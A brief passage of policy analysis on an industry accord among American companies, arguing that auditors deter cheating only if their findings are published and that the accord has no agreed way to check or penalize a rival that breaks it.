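The accord could make a later cap easier to enforce among American companies, because they would already have auditors and a board member responsible for compliance. But an auditor deters cheating only if competitors learn what the auditor finds, and the timetable includes no promise to publish the findings. A company that suspects a rival of breaking the accord has no agreed way to check or penalize it. The company could stop complying too, which would weaken the accord.
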